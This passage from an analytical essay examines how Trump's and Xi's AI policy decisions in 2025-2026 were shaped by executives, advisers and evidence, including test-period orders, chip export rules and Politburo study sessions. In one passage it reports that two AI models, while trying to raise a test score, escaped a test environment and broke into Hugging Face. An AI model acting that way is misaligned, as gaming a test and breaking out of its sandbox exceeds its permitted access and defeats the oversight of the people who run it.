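The two verdicts are partly compatible, because a forecast that comes true a few months late counts as a miss for the Ledger and as slight optimism for Todd. Which verdict matters more depends on the decision. A one-year error matters little to a minister planning power stations, but a lot to one who promises voters that AI will shorten hospital queues before the next election.

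Todd's result also comes from a period when progress sped up, so anyone who always predicts fast progress would look accurate. Todd had a stake in the question too, having argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, although he scored his own forecasts as too slow. During the internet boom, by contrast, the industry overstated growth. In 1998 the US Commerce Department repeated a telecommunications industry claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean growth of more than twelvefold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, found that traffic was roughly doubling each year. Telephone companies laid far more cable than anyone needed, and several of them went bankrupt.

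The executives have also predicted AI's capabilities better than its economic effects. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and that none have occurred. An executive's good record of predicting AI's mathematics scores therefore doesn't give a leader proof that AI will be transformative.

Executives who are right about the technology can still be biased advisers on policy. The Stack reported that in 2026 seven heads of large European technology companies, including Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, met von der Leyen and called for more lenient AI rules. They may know better than her officials how fast the models are improving, and she can check their claims about this against test results. But whether the rules are too strict depends partly on how much risk Europeans should bear for growth, and the companies would keep much of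 the gain while other people bore much of the risk.

Clinton's officials had trouble separating these two kinds of claim. By Magaziner's account, they laughed at his forecasts of the internet's growth, which turned out to be too low. Yet the president's policy assumed that companies would protect their customers' privacy without a law, which deserved more suspicion than the forecasts.

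## What changed Donald Trump's decisions on AI in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump takes calls from technology executives more readily than most leaders do. In 2026 they began to give him contradictory advice about AI, which makes it easier to see whom he listens to. His public message has hardly changed since he returned to office in January 2025. He says that the United States is ahead of China and that regulation must not slow it down. His decisions have been less consistent. The table below lists the main ones and the people who reportedly had contact with him around the time. Much of the information about those contacts comes from anonymous aides.

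| Date | What prompted it | In contact with Trump | What he said | What he or his government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to July 2025 | His return to office | Sacks | America would win the AI race | Repealed Biden's AI order and published a plan to deregulate |
| December 2025 | Nvidia's lobbying | Huang | Xi had responded positively | Let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a 25% fee |
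| 21 May 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos model | Sacks, Musk, Zuckerberg | He "didn't like certain aspects" of the order | Postponed an order on testing new models |
| 2 June | The same | Unclear, though aides had hoped to talk him round | Little, since he signed quietly | Signed an order with a shorter testing period |
| 12 June | A safety concern about Anthropic's Fable 5 | Unclear | Unclear | Commerce Department restricted foreign access |
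| Mid-September | Warnings of human extinction | Huang | Fears of catastrophe were a "hoax" | Announced a new post of AI "czar" |
| 29 September | The same, and reports of rogue AI agents | Huang, Musk, Amodei and others | Companies "have to self-police" | Agreed a voluntary accord |
| Early October | Scattered AI policy | Clayton | Clayton would lead a "Super Intelligence Force" | Set up a task force with 120 days to do its work |
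| 16 November | A loophole in chip controls | Bessent, Lutnick | He understood "both sides" | Government closed the loophole, but Trump left the matter open |
| 22 November | The fall in Nvidia's shares after Huang resigned | Nvidia's board | The board needed "courage" | Pressed the board to reinstate Huang |

### Deregulation and chips in 2025

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's AI order five months before Trump chose David Sacks as his AI adviser, so the repeal did not depend on Sacks's appointment. But Sacks had already held a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco, and other technology investors were also donating. The repeal fits the conviction account and the industry account about equally well. Trump also liked undoing Biden's work whatever the subject.

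Once in office, Sacks helped turn this promise into a broader policy. According to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), he based it on the premise that China, not catastrophic risk, was the overriding threat. Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument at a summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*). That July the administration published a plan with more than 90 actions. In a speech the same day, Trump said that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it", CIO Dive reported.

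Trump's decisions on chips followed less obviously from wanting to win. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July, and within days the company announced that the government would grant the licences. In December Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% fee to the government. Lawmakers from both parties had warned that such sales could erode America's lead, and Chinese regulators later blocked most of them, according to The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026).

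Chip policy is the strongest evidence for the industry account. Huang had a lot of money at stake and access to the president, and the policy changed in the direction he wanted. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that Trump answered his texts at any hour. In Washington he argued that restrictions had not slowed Chinese AI. Rivalry with China can't explain the change by itself, because the same rivalry had led Biden to tighten the controls. But Trump liked striking deals long before he met Huang, and a fee on every chip let him present the sales as a deal.

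Steve Bannon, a former adviser with a large following among Trump's voters, called the president's alliance with technology companies "crony capitalism" and warned that AI would destroy those voters' jobs. Polls also showed deep public concern about AI. Electoral incentives nevertheless had little visible effect on Trump's AI policy in 2025.

### Mythos and the order Trump didn't sign

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company let only selected organisations use it. The administration had little reason to trust Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a "supply chain risk" and in effect blacklisted about a month earlier. Yet by early May the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release, and Axios described Mythos as the first model to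 cause panic.

Of the episodes in Trump's record, the response to Mythos best supports the view that evidence changed his decisions. Anthropic shared the model with the government, so officials could check for themselves what it could do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then turned out to be almost as capable, so the evidence of danger did not depend on one company's claims. A warning that officials can check should change their minds even if they dislike the people who give it.

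The reports describe alarm among officials but reveal little about Trump's own reaction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, which relies mostly on unnamed sources, reports that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, who had not usually dealt with AI, took Bessent's concerns seriously and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. As with the 1941 British report on the atomic bomb, the evidence seems to have persuaded advisers first. It was also evidence about hacking, so someone could accept all of it and still think AGI was a fantasy.

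Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, began negotiating with the companies at the end of April. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the resulting draft let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, had suggested something much stricter, a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Wiles rebuked him on social media and wrote that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

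Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing when executives were already travelling to the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. Sacks had phoned him that day, according to press accounts. Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models, had made similar calls. Sacks had left his White House post in March and had reportedly told officials earlier that week that he would not oppose the order. But Politico reported that he then warned Trump that voluntary testing would work like licensing in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

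A simple version of the industry account doesn't explain this decision, because Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they supported the order. The companies were divided, and Trump sided with the people who phoned him. The evidence account doesn't explain it either, since none of the callers is reported to have told him anything new about Mythos. His voters seem to have wanted him to sign. More than 60 of his supporters, including Bannon, had just asked him in an open letter to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters published the next day, 79% favoured government testing. The Future of Life Institute, which released the poll, campaigns on the risks of AI, but other polls also found most Republicans were uneasy about the technology.

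Conviction helps to explain why the calls worked, because Sacks only had to persuade Trump that this order was a form of regulation and would help China, not change his general views. But it doesn't explain why Trump had been ready to sign until that day. Perhaps he hadn't looked at the order closely, and the aides who favoured it had presented it to him as a security measure. Trump reads little, so the last person to describe a document to him can have a lot of influence. That fits the adviser account, but Sacks was also a technology investor, so this episode can't separate it from the industry account.

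The calls had less effect than it first seemed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Trump quietly signed an order after all on 2 June. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) says the order let the government see the most capable models up to 30 days before wider release. Basu attributes the change to Sacks and industry leaders, who had warned that three months was an eternity in AI.

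Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. Tech Policy Press found that both versions explicitly ruled out a compulsory licence, so the draft had already dealt with Sacks's fear of licensing. The shorter testing period is therefore the main known difference, and because the scheme is voluntary, a company could always have offered less time. Sacks's side delayed the order by twelve days and cut the longest possible test by two thirds, but Bessent and Wiles still got the early look at new models that they wanted.

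### The June clash over Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model for the general public, on Tuesday 9 June and had taken it offline by Friday. It took Mythos down as well. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had sent the company a private letter restricting foreign access. The apparent causes were a concern that users could bypass the model's safeguards and a phone call from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon.

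Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Axios judged that it effectively created a licensing regime, ten days after Trump had signed an order ruling one out. Trump's role is unclear. Amazon had taken its concerns to Bessent, and the unnamed officials who described the episode talked more about Lutnick and Bessent than about the president. But Trump doesn't seem to have minded. The following week, Lutnick led talks on widening access to advanced models at the G7 summit in Évian, then stood beside Trump at the summit's press conference.

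Trump's dislike of regulation alone would not have led his government to impose this restriction. Within three days, a specific fault in one product had brought a stricter response than months of general argument had. Officials could act on the fault without accepting a forecast about AGI. This supports the evidence account, although supporters of the industry account can point out that the warning came from another chief executive. The restriction was also hard to reconcile with the administration's leniency on chips. According to publicity for Schneider's podcast, Canadians could not use the models, while loopholes still allowed the chips used to make them to go to China.

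### The camps around the president

In late May, two senior White House officials told Politico anonymously that the West Wing had split into three camps, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). Lutnick does not fit neatly into any of them. He resisted restrictions on Nvidia's chips, according to *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026).

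| People | What they wanted | What they reportedly told Trump | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Light regulation, to stay ahead of China | Voluntary tests would turn into licensing | Press reports of a private call |
| Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles | A voluntary first look at new models | Unknown, as they worked behind the scenes | Mostly anonymous officials |
| Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Emil Michael | Tighter limits on models like Mythos, to keep them from China | Unknown | Anonymous officials |
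| Howard Lutnick | Commerce to stay in charge of testing, and no new chip limits | Limits on chips would start a trade war, an argument he may have made to others | *Washington Post* reports |

The camps were probably less distinct than this. By October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described Michael, like Sacks, as wary of slowing down the leading companies. He may have changed his mind, or he may always have wanted American models to advance quickly and stay out of Chinese hands. Hegseth was openly hostile to Anthropic, so he may have wanted to restrict Mythos partly because Anthropic made it. Bessent and Cairncross both wanted some oversight, but they quarrelled over who was in charge and whether Cairncross was moving fast enough.

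Anonymous officials also have their own motives. One of Politico's two sources insisted that the May order had been "delayed", not cancelled, and clearly hoped to revive it. The source was right in this case, as Trump signed it four days after the TechCentral.ie summary appeared.

Lutnick's resistance on chips suggests that Trump's officials sometimes obstructed him. According to the *Washington Post* reporters, Trump had told Lutnick to pursue restrictions on Nvidia's chips, and Lutnick argued against them. Ronald Reagan's defence secretary similarly resisted him over Lebanon. If the report is accurate, the Trump government's chip policy may have made him look more lenient than he was, at least for a time.

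The White House rejects the idea that any group steers the president. Its spokesman Kush Desai told Basu that Trump "has always listened to a variety of opinions" from experts, and that his open line to technology leaders was a major reason America's lead in AI had widened. Trump does hear a variety of opinions. He has met Amodei as well as Huang, and his officials consulted the companies for weeks before the May order. But he could still follow only a few of the people he hears. Desai's second claim is harder to test, because American companies already led when Trump took office and had far more money and chips than their Chinese rivals. Trump's open line to Huang may even have hurt that lead, since it helped produce a decision to sell China better chips.

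### The warnings of September

By September 2026 Trump had more reason to worry about AI than he had in May. In July two OpenAI models trying to improve a test score escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, then left Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". More than 20 members of Congress called for more regulation. Amodei urged the leading companies to slow down. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk backed his call for caution, although Musk had helped to stop the testing order four months earlier.

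Trump then became more dismissive of AI's dangers, although both the evidence account and a simple head count of AI executives suggest that he should have become more cautious. In mid-September he phoned Huang, who was on stage in Los Angeles at a conference run by *All-In*, the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. With the audience listening, Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax" and said, "The robots are not going to be taking over the world." He also wrote on his social network that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (high IQ!) PRESIDENT".

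Huang also told audiences that predictions of catastrophe had no basis in science and that the recent incidents "did no harm". Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the companies that were talking about slowing down, so a slowdown could cost it a lot of money. Samuel Hammond, a policy researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Bloomberg Businessweek that Huang was "really good at speaking [Trump's] language".

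But Trump made the call himself, to a friendly crowd, which is the audience a president who already thought the warnings were nonsense would choose. His own conviction explains what happened in September better than industry influence does, because the executives had split and he followed the ones who shared his view. Huang may have supplied arguments for a belief Trump already held.

The kind of warning may also explain the difference between spring and autumn. Officials could test whether Mythos could break into software, and a hostile listener could not easily explain the result away. Nobody can test whether AI will cause human extinction. The statesmen Robert Jervis studied found it easiest to fit news into their old beliefs when it was ambiguous, and warnings of extinction were very ambiguous. The hosts of *All-In* described the uproar over Coxon as an orchestrated campaign by "doomers".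 The Hugging Face break-in was more concrete, but a listener who trusted Huang could treat it as a harmless accident.

### The accord and the name "super intelligence"

On 29 September the executives had lunch with Trump at the White House. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left, and that Amodei also attended. Afterwards Trump announced that he and the companies had signed a voluntary accord that included internal and external reviews of their technology, and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance also praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them.

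The accord may have been a small concession to the worried executives, since Trump had been calling their fears a hoax two weeks earlier, but he didn't have to take back anything he had said. The promise of self-policing let him respond to public anxiety without a law, and it was acceptable enough to both Huang and Amodei that they sat at the same table. Because the compromise required so little of him, all five accounts can explain it.

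Trump also promised that day never to stifle "a technology that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", which is almost word for word the claim that AI will be transformative. He was launching a government chatbot and had every reason to promote the technology, so the remark is weak evidence that he believes it. But he evidently sees no conflict between calling AI bigger than the industrial revolution and calling its worst dangers a hoax. Someone who wanted to change his policy would have to persuade him that AI could go badly wrong, because persuading him that it is important would not help.

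Trump had already used the word "stifle" in the June order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, where he declared that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The repetition could reflect a fixed conviction, or it could mean that the same aides drafted both texts.

Trump's use of the name "super intelligence", which he had imposed on government agencies that month, is even weaker evidence of what he believes about AI. He also applies it to the chatbot he was launching, which helps people find public services, so how often he uses the phrase does not show how much he thinks about machines far more capable than people. He may simply prefer how it sounds. The Commerce Department's testing centre has had to rename itself the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

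In September 2026, Trump was still talking about beating China, as he had in 2025. He said the AI race would have a winner and a loser and no "second place". He and Xi had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but he said he had not wanted to do much with China: "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

On the incentive account, the rivalry itself explains this, but Biden faced the same rival and drew different conclusions about chips and safety tests. Trump has more often treated the rivalry as a reason not to regulate American companies than as a reason to keep chips from Chinese ones. He seems to be using China to argue for a conviction he holds about regulation and trade. He could also be repeating the views of technology company owners, if they are most of the people who call him.

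### The Super Intelligence Force

At the start of October Trump made Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, AI czar. Clayton would lead a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Its members include Vance and Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Chamath Palihapitiya, another host of *All-In*, had been mentioned as a possible czar, so Sacks's circle did not get everything it might have wanted.

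Choosing Clayton also put one man in charge of both AI policy and the office that assembles the President's Daily Brief. He could get findings about AI to Trump quickly, but analysts might hesitate to write something that undermined their director's policy.

The force has 120 days to finish its work, until about the beginning of February 2027. Scott Kupor, its co-chair and a Silicon Valley veteran, told Curi on the record that fixed rules could soon be out of date and have unintended consequences. He suggested that existing agencies might end up dividing the work of regulating AI. He and other officials think outside audits and reports to company boards can be about as powerful as government oversight, because securities law gives them serious consequences.

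Kupor said the president had explicitly ordered that nothing hold up innovation and that America stay ahead while finding a safe path. "We need to win," he said, adding that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on that point. If so, the task force can use evidence to choose how to carry out Trump's policy but not to question its aim. A leader with firm convictions would probably use a task force this way, but a president who wanted to settle a quarrel among his advisers might give the same instructions.

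Outsiders will struggle to tell what evidence reaches Trump. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). This could bring test results closer to the president, but it raised doubts about the centre's independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) noted that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration has also declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing scheme, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

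### Huang and Wiles leave

In November two people reputed to influence Trump's AI policy left their jobs within days of each other. Wiles moved to Trump's political operation, and Stephen Miller, one of Trump's most trusted advisers, replaced her on 9 November, just after Republicans lost control of Congress (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). Then Huang resigned from Nvidia (Fried, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Jensen out*). *Trump backs campaign to reinstate Huang as CEO of Nvidia* (PBS News, 2026) reported that the board had apparently forced him out over extramarital affairs, including one with a Chinese businesswoman suspected of working for Beijing's intelligence services.

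If Huang's influence kept Trump lenient about chips, policy should have hardened after Huang resigned, and at first it seemed to. Chinese companies could not normally buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent computing power from data centres outside China that used those chips. Within days of Huang's resignation, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this loophole. Commerce wrote in the rule that it had acted at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, thought this unusual wording meant that Lutnick's department had been "dragged kicking and screaming".

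Trump himself did not take a harder line. Within hours he told reporters that he understood "both sides" of the argument, that acting could cause "a blow-up with China", and that he would make a decision. He also said that bringing Huang back "certainly isn't a bad idea", a day after Bessent said on television that Nvidia should look for a new leader outside the company.

Over the following weekend Trump dialled into a meeting of Nvidia's board and told it to reinstate Huang, according to a Semafor report described in Tangermann's *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (2026). The board had ruled out Huang's return less than a week earlier, but voted unanimously for it on Sunday 22 November. Trump told CNBC that the directors had wanted an assurance about national security and that his government had given them one. He publicly called Huang's return essential for the company and the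 economy (Horsley, Bond and Kurtzleben, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*, 2026). Some lawmakers called the reinstatement "reckless" (CBS News, *Trump and tech leaders cheer Jensen Huang's Nvidia return*, 2026).

Trump's position stayed the same while Huang was out of office, which favours the conviction account over the industry account. But this is weak evidence, because Huang was gone for less than two weeks and could still have texted the president. Trump was also leaving for trade talks in China, which gave him a separate reason to play down the new rule. And the scandal had drawn attention to Nvidia's links with China, which gave officials who wanted tighter controls an unusually good opportunity to push for them.

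The board meeting is better evidence of how much Huang and his company matter to Trump, because a president takes a political risk when he intervenes for an executive suspected of a security lapse. But Nvidia's fall had helped to wipe out the Nasdaq share index's gains for the year, and its shares rose by more than 34% on the Monday after the vote. Any president would have wanted to stop the slide, so the incentive account can explain why Trump cared, but not why he was so sure that Huang was the answer when his own treasury secretary wanted an outsider.

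Wiles's departure tests the adviser account. She had favoured some oversight, so if that account is right, policy should drift towards Sacks's position without her. By early December, nothing Trump had said or signed clearly showed this drift. Her departure did affect how the White House worked. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, from December, describes Wiles as the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months, who had coordinated the many departments with a part in AI policy. Staff upheavals had left the White House looking for a way to replace that work.

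This suggests that Wiles mattered mainly because she could help decide which proposals reached Trump and whether departments cooperated afterwards. She may never have changed what he thought about AI. The election result also doesn't seem to have changed his position, even though most voters wanted more regulation than he did. A month is too short to be sure of either conclusion. The Super Intelligence Force's recommendations are likely to be the first big AI proposal to reach Trump without Wiles to manage it.

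## How Xi Jinping and the Chinese leadership learn about AI

Xi Jinping's aides almost never talk to reporters, unlike Donald Trump's, whose accounts let reporters reconstruct many of his decisions. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on Chinese state media, which publish what the Communist Party wants people to know. But the party is proud of how it educates its leaders, and some of the scholars who teach them have described the process.

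### Lectures for the Politburo

The Politburo, the party's two dozen or so most senior officials, has met every month or two since December 2002 to study a single subject. An expert usually lectures for about 80 minutes, the leaders ask questions and talk for 30, and the party's general secretary, now Xi, closes with ten minutes of remarks (Gore 2020, *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*).

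Politburo members can propose topics from the areas they oversee, and party offices and policy institutes can propose others. Gore presumes that the general secretary makes the final choice. The party's Central Policy Research Office then looks for a lecturer with help from the relevant ministries. It apparently also vets the text of the lecture.

For *Where 'top student' has a new meaning* (2011), Wu, Jiang and Li interviewed scholars who had lectured to China's leaders under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao. The scholars usually had three to six months to prepare, and party officials sent their drafts back for changes. Jia Kang, a finance ministry researcher, said lecturers could not raise any point that was not in the agreed notes. Zhou Dadi, an energy specialist, said that when experts disagreed, the lecturer had to tell the leaders and identify the mainstream view. If the same rule applies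 now, a scientist who expects AGI in three years could tell Xi so, but might have to call it a minority opinion.

The lecturers mostly doubted that one talk could change a policy. Jia called the influence "subtle and imperceptible". Some talks came shortly before a related decision. For example, an education official lectured in August 2006, and the following May the government announced free places for trainee teachers. But party offices choose subjects they are already working on, so the government may have made the same decision without the lecture.

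Xi has changed who speaks at the sessions. All 88 lecturers in Hu's first term were scholars, but Xi invited 35 officials, executives and other non-scholars in his own first term. Some sessions have no lecturer. Gore concludes that Xi increasingly uses the meetings to push his own ideas. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*, senior ministry officials often study what Xi said at sessions relevant to their work.

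The state news agency Xinhua reports the topic of a Politburo study session, the lecturer and parts of Xi's remarks, but not the discussion. The full remarks sometimes appear much later. Xi spoke to the Politburo about Marxist economics in November 2015, but the party did not publish the speech until August 2020. Published accounts are therefore good evidence of what Xi wants officials to do, but much weaker evidence of what he learned or asked.

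### Reports, academicians, ministries and founders

Chinese leaders also read internal reference reports, which journalists at Xinhua and researchers at state institutes write for officials. The most restricted go only to the top leaders. A leader can write a comment in the margin, which officials treat as an instruction. These reports may be the most important channel for claims about AI, but they are secret, so outsiders cannot say what Xi has read in them about it.

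Academicians, the members of China's national academies of science and engineering, are easier to trace because they hold public posts, and a few of them appear repeatedly. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured to the Politburo on AI in 2018. He also sat on the committee that advises on the national AI plan. The *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Education Regarding the Establishment* of an advisory group at the ministry lists him as the group's deputy head. Pan Yunhe, a former president of Zhejiang University, led the national committee. If these men were wrong about AI, Xi might hear the same mistake through several channels and take the repetition for independent agreement.

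Ministries supply lecturers from their own research institutes and draft many of the plans that leaders approve. They also have interests to protect. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) attributes that year's national AI plan largely to the science ministry, which was losing influence and tied AI to almost every other programme it ran.

Xi also meets company founders. In February 2025 he held a meeting with private business leaders, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and Jack Ma of Alibaba. Founders may know more than academicians about the newest models, but they take a much bigger risk than American executives do if they tell their leader that his policy is wrong. Jensen Huang could argue openly against Washington's chip policy and keep Trump's friendship. In China, regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ma's finance company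 in 2020, days after he criticised them in a speech.

### What Xi said about AI in 2018 and 2025

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018 and its second on 25 April 2025. Readers can compare the two using the accounts in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) and Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
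|---|---|---|
| Lecturer | Gao Wen | Zheng Nanning, a specialist in computer vision and self-driving cars |
| Why AI matters | A "strategic technology" in a new scientific and industrial revolution | Nearly the same words |
| Self-reliance | China must hold the core technologies in its own hands | The same, with advanced chips and basic software named as the priorities |
| Risk | Brief remarks at the end of a passage on public services | A separate passage on "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
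| What to do about risk | Analyse and prevent it, and study law and ethics | Also set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Other countries | Rivals in a technological competition | Also partners, with help for poorer countries |

The idea of self-reliance predated 2025. Six months before the first session, the United States had cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts and nearly ruined it. By the second, Washington had been restricting China's access to AI chips for two and a half years, so Xi had a much clearer idea of what China lacked. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialist comments, Paul Triolo calls the passage on chips and software a direct response to what Beijing probably sees as an existential threat. The incentive account explains this change well, since any Chinese leader would have wanted chips that a rival could not cut off.

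The passage on risk is harder to explain. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment calls it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to then. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, agree that the word "unprecedented" was new, but think Xi was mainly giving more emphasis to existing policy. Xi named no particular danger, so he could have meant machines that escape human control or chatbots that criticise the party.

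Translation can also make the change look bigger than it was. In both 2018 and 2025, Xi wanted AI to be *anquan*, reliable, and controllable. *Anquan* can mean either "safe" or "secure", and DigiChina used "secure" in 2018 while the 2025 translators used "safety". Someone who read only the English might think Xi had moved from worrying about spies to worrying about accidents, even though he had used the same word.

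Since then the leadership has spent more time on technology. Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions have covered it, compared with about 15% between 2018 and 2023. The January 2026 session was on "future industries", including nuclear fusion and quantum computing. Twelve days later Premier Li Qiang held a study session on AI for the State Council, China's cabinet. He called for progress in innovation, industry and applications, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026).

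### Was AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment"?

According to a popular story, China's leaders began to take AI seriously because a computer program beat the best human players at Go, a board game that began in China. The program, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the Chinese player who was then the best in the world, in May 2017. In a book excerpted by the Canadian broadcaster TVO, the investor Kai-Fu Lee called this China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into a space race. Less than two months after Ke Jie's last game, the Chinese government announced a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

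Two unnamed professors who had advised the government said the Go defeats played a role in the plan, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*.

AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie came too late to have prompted China's national AI plan. The State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) is dated 8 July, six weeks after Ke's last game. It covers research, industry, education, law and defence, and sets targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Creemers and colleagues describe it as a list of wishes from many parts of the bureaucracy, with phrases added to placate departments that felt slighted. Officials could hardly have negotiated all that in six weeks.

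The government had also been working on AI before either match. In July 2015 the State Council included it in "Internet Plus", a programme to bring the internet into traditional industries. A follow-up plan, *"Internet Plus" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action Plan*, set targets for 2018, including a market on the scale of 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion). By 2016 Pan was urging the government to promote what he called "AI 2.0". Its five parts, all of which are also in the 2017 plan, were intelligence based on big data, crowds of internet users, mixed media, people working with machines, and autonomous systems.

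Lee Sedol's defeat could still have mattered, because it came sixteen months before the plan, and Pan used it to show that AI was making breakthroughs. But Chinese planners had other reasons to hurry. The Obama administration published a national AI research strategy in October 2016, and American technology companies were spending heavily. AlphaGo probably helped the planners in roughly the way *WarGames* helped Ronald Reagan's officials, by giving people who already had a proposal a better chance of getting it approved. None of this evidence concerns Xi himself. The two professors described the effect on the government's ambitions, and no public record shows what Xi thought when Ke Jie lost.

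### What does Xi believe?

Some observers think Xi is seriously worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. They point to his contact with Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University professor who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In May 2024, Yao and other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that advanced AI could escape human control. The next month Xi answered a letter from Yao and praised his work. In July the party's Central Committee called for an oversight system to ensure AI safety, and a party study guide on that decision warned against growth that sacrifices safety. Singer adds that Xi's description of AI as a "public good" in 2025 resembles the language of a statement Chinese and Western scientists issued in Venice in 2024.

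The letter is the weakest part of this case. Xi's published reply was mostly about training scientists and making China strong in technology, and Yao would have deserved such a letter even if he had never warned about AI's dangers. The party texts are better evidence, but one sentence on safety in a long decision about reform doesn't show how much safety matters to Xi. Singer himself says that people who worry about AI safety are still a minority in Chinese technology policy.

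Other observers think Xi sees AI as a useful tool for industry and has little interest in AGI. China Policy's *Politburo studies AI developments* notes that the government's annual work report in March 2025 renewed its commitment to "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the economy. That August the State Council set a 2030 target of getting AI devices and agents into more than 90% of the areas they could serve. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argues in DigiChina's *Forum* that Beijing has not put its main resources behind a few chosen AGI companies because it thinks it can win by adopting AI widely. Helen Toner of Georgetown University points out that the account of the 2025 session mentions neither language models nor AGI. She thinks the choice of Zheng, who works outside the field that has boomed, suggests the Politburo wasn't especially interested in the boom.

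Advisers may have given Beijing reasons for this view. In 2016 Pan thought machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years. He may well have changed his mind since, but at the time ministries were already building programmes around his proposals.

The leaders' silence about AGI is ambiguous too. Toner cautions that they may be avoiding the subject only in front of an outside audience. A government secretly racing towards AGI would have no reason to announce it, and one that lacked chips might emphasize applications because it couldn't compete. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute reads the party's talk of a "paradigm shift" in science as tacit support for AGI, provided it is useful and reasonably safe.

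The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A leader can want AI in every factory and also fear losing control of it. Someone who expected AI to reach 90% of an economy within five years would be close to believing in transformative AI, whatever he thought of AGI. The party has always insisted on controlling powerful things, from the army to the internet, so Xi's demand that AI stay controllable may come more from that conviction than from anything Yao or Zheng told him.

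Several kinds of document could settle more of the dispute, if they ever became public:

- The full text of Xi's remarks in April 2025, which would show whether he named the "unprecedented" risks.
- Zheng's lecture and a record of the questions. If Xi asked how soon machines might outperform people at research, he was interested in AGI. If every question was about chips and jobs, he probably wasn't.
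- Internal reference reports on AI with Xi's comments in the margin.
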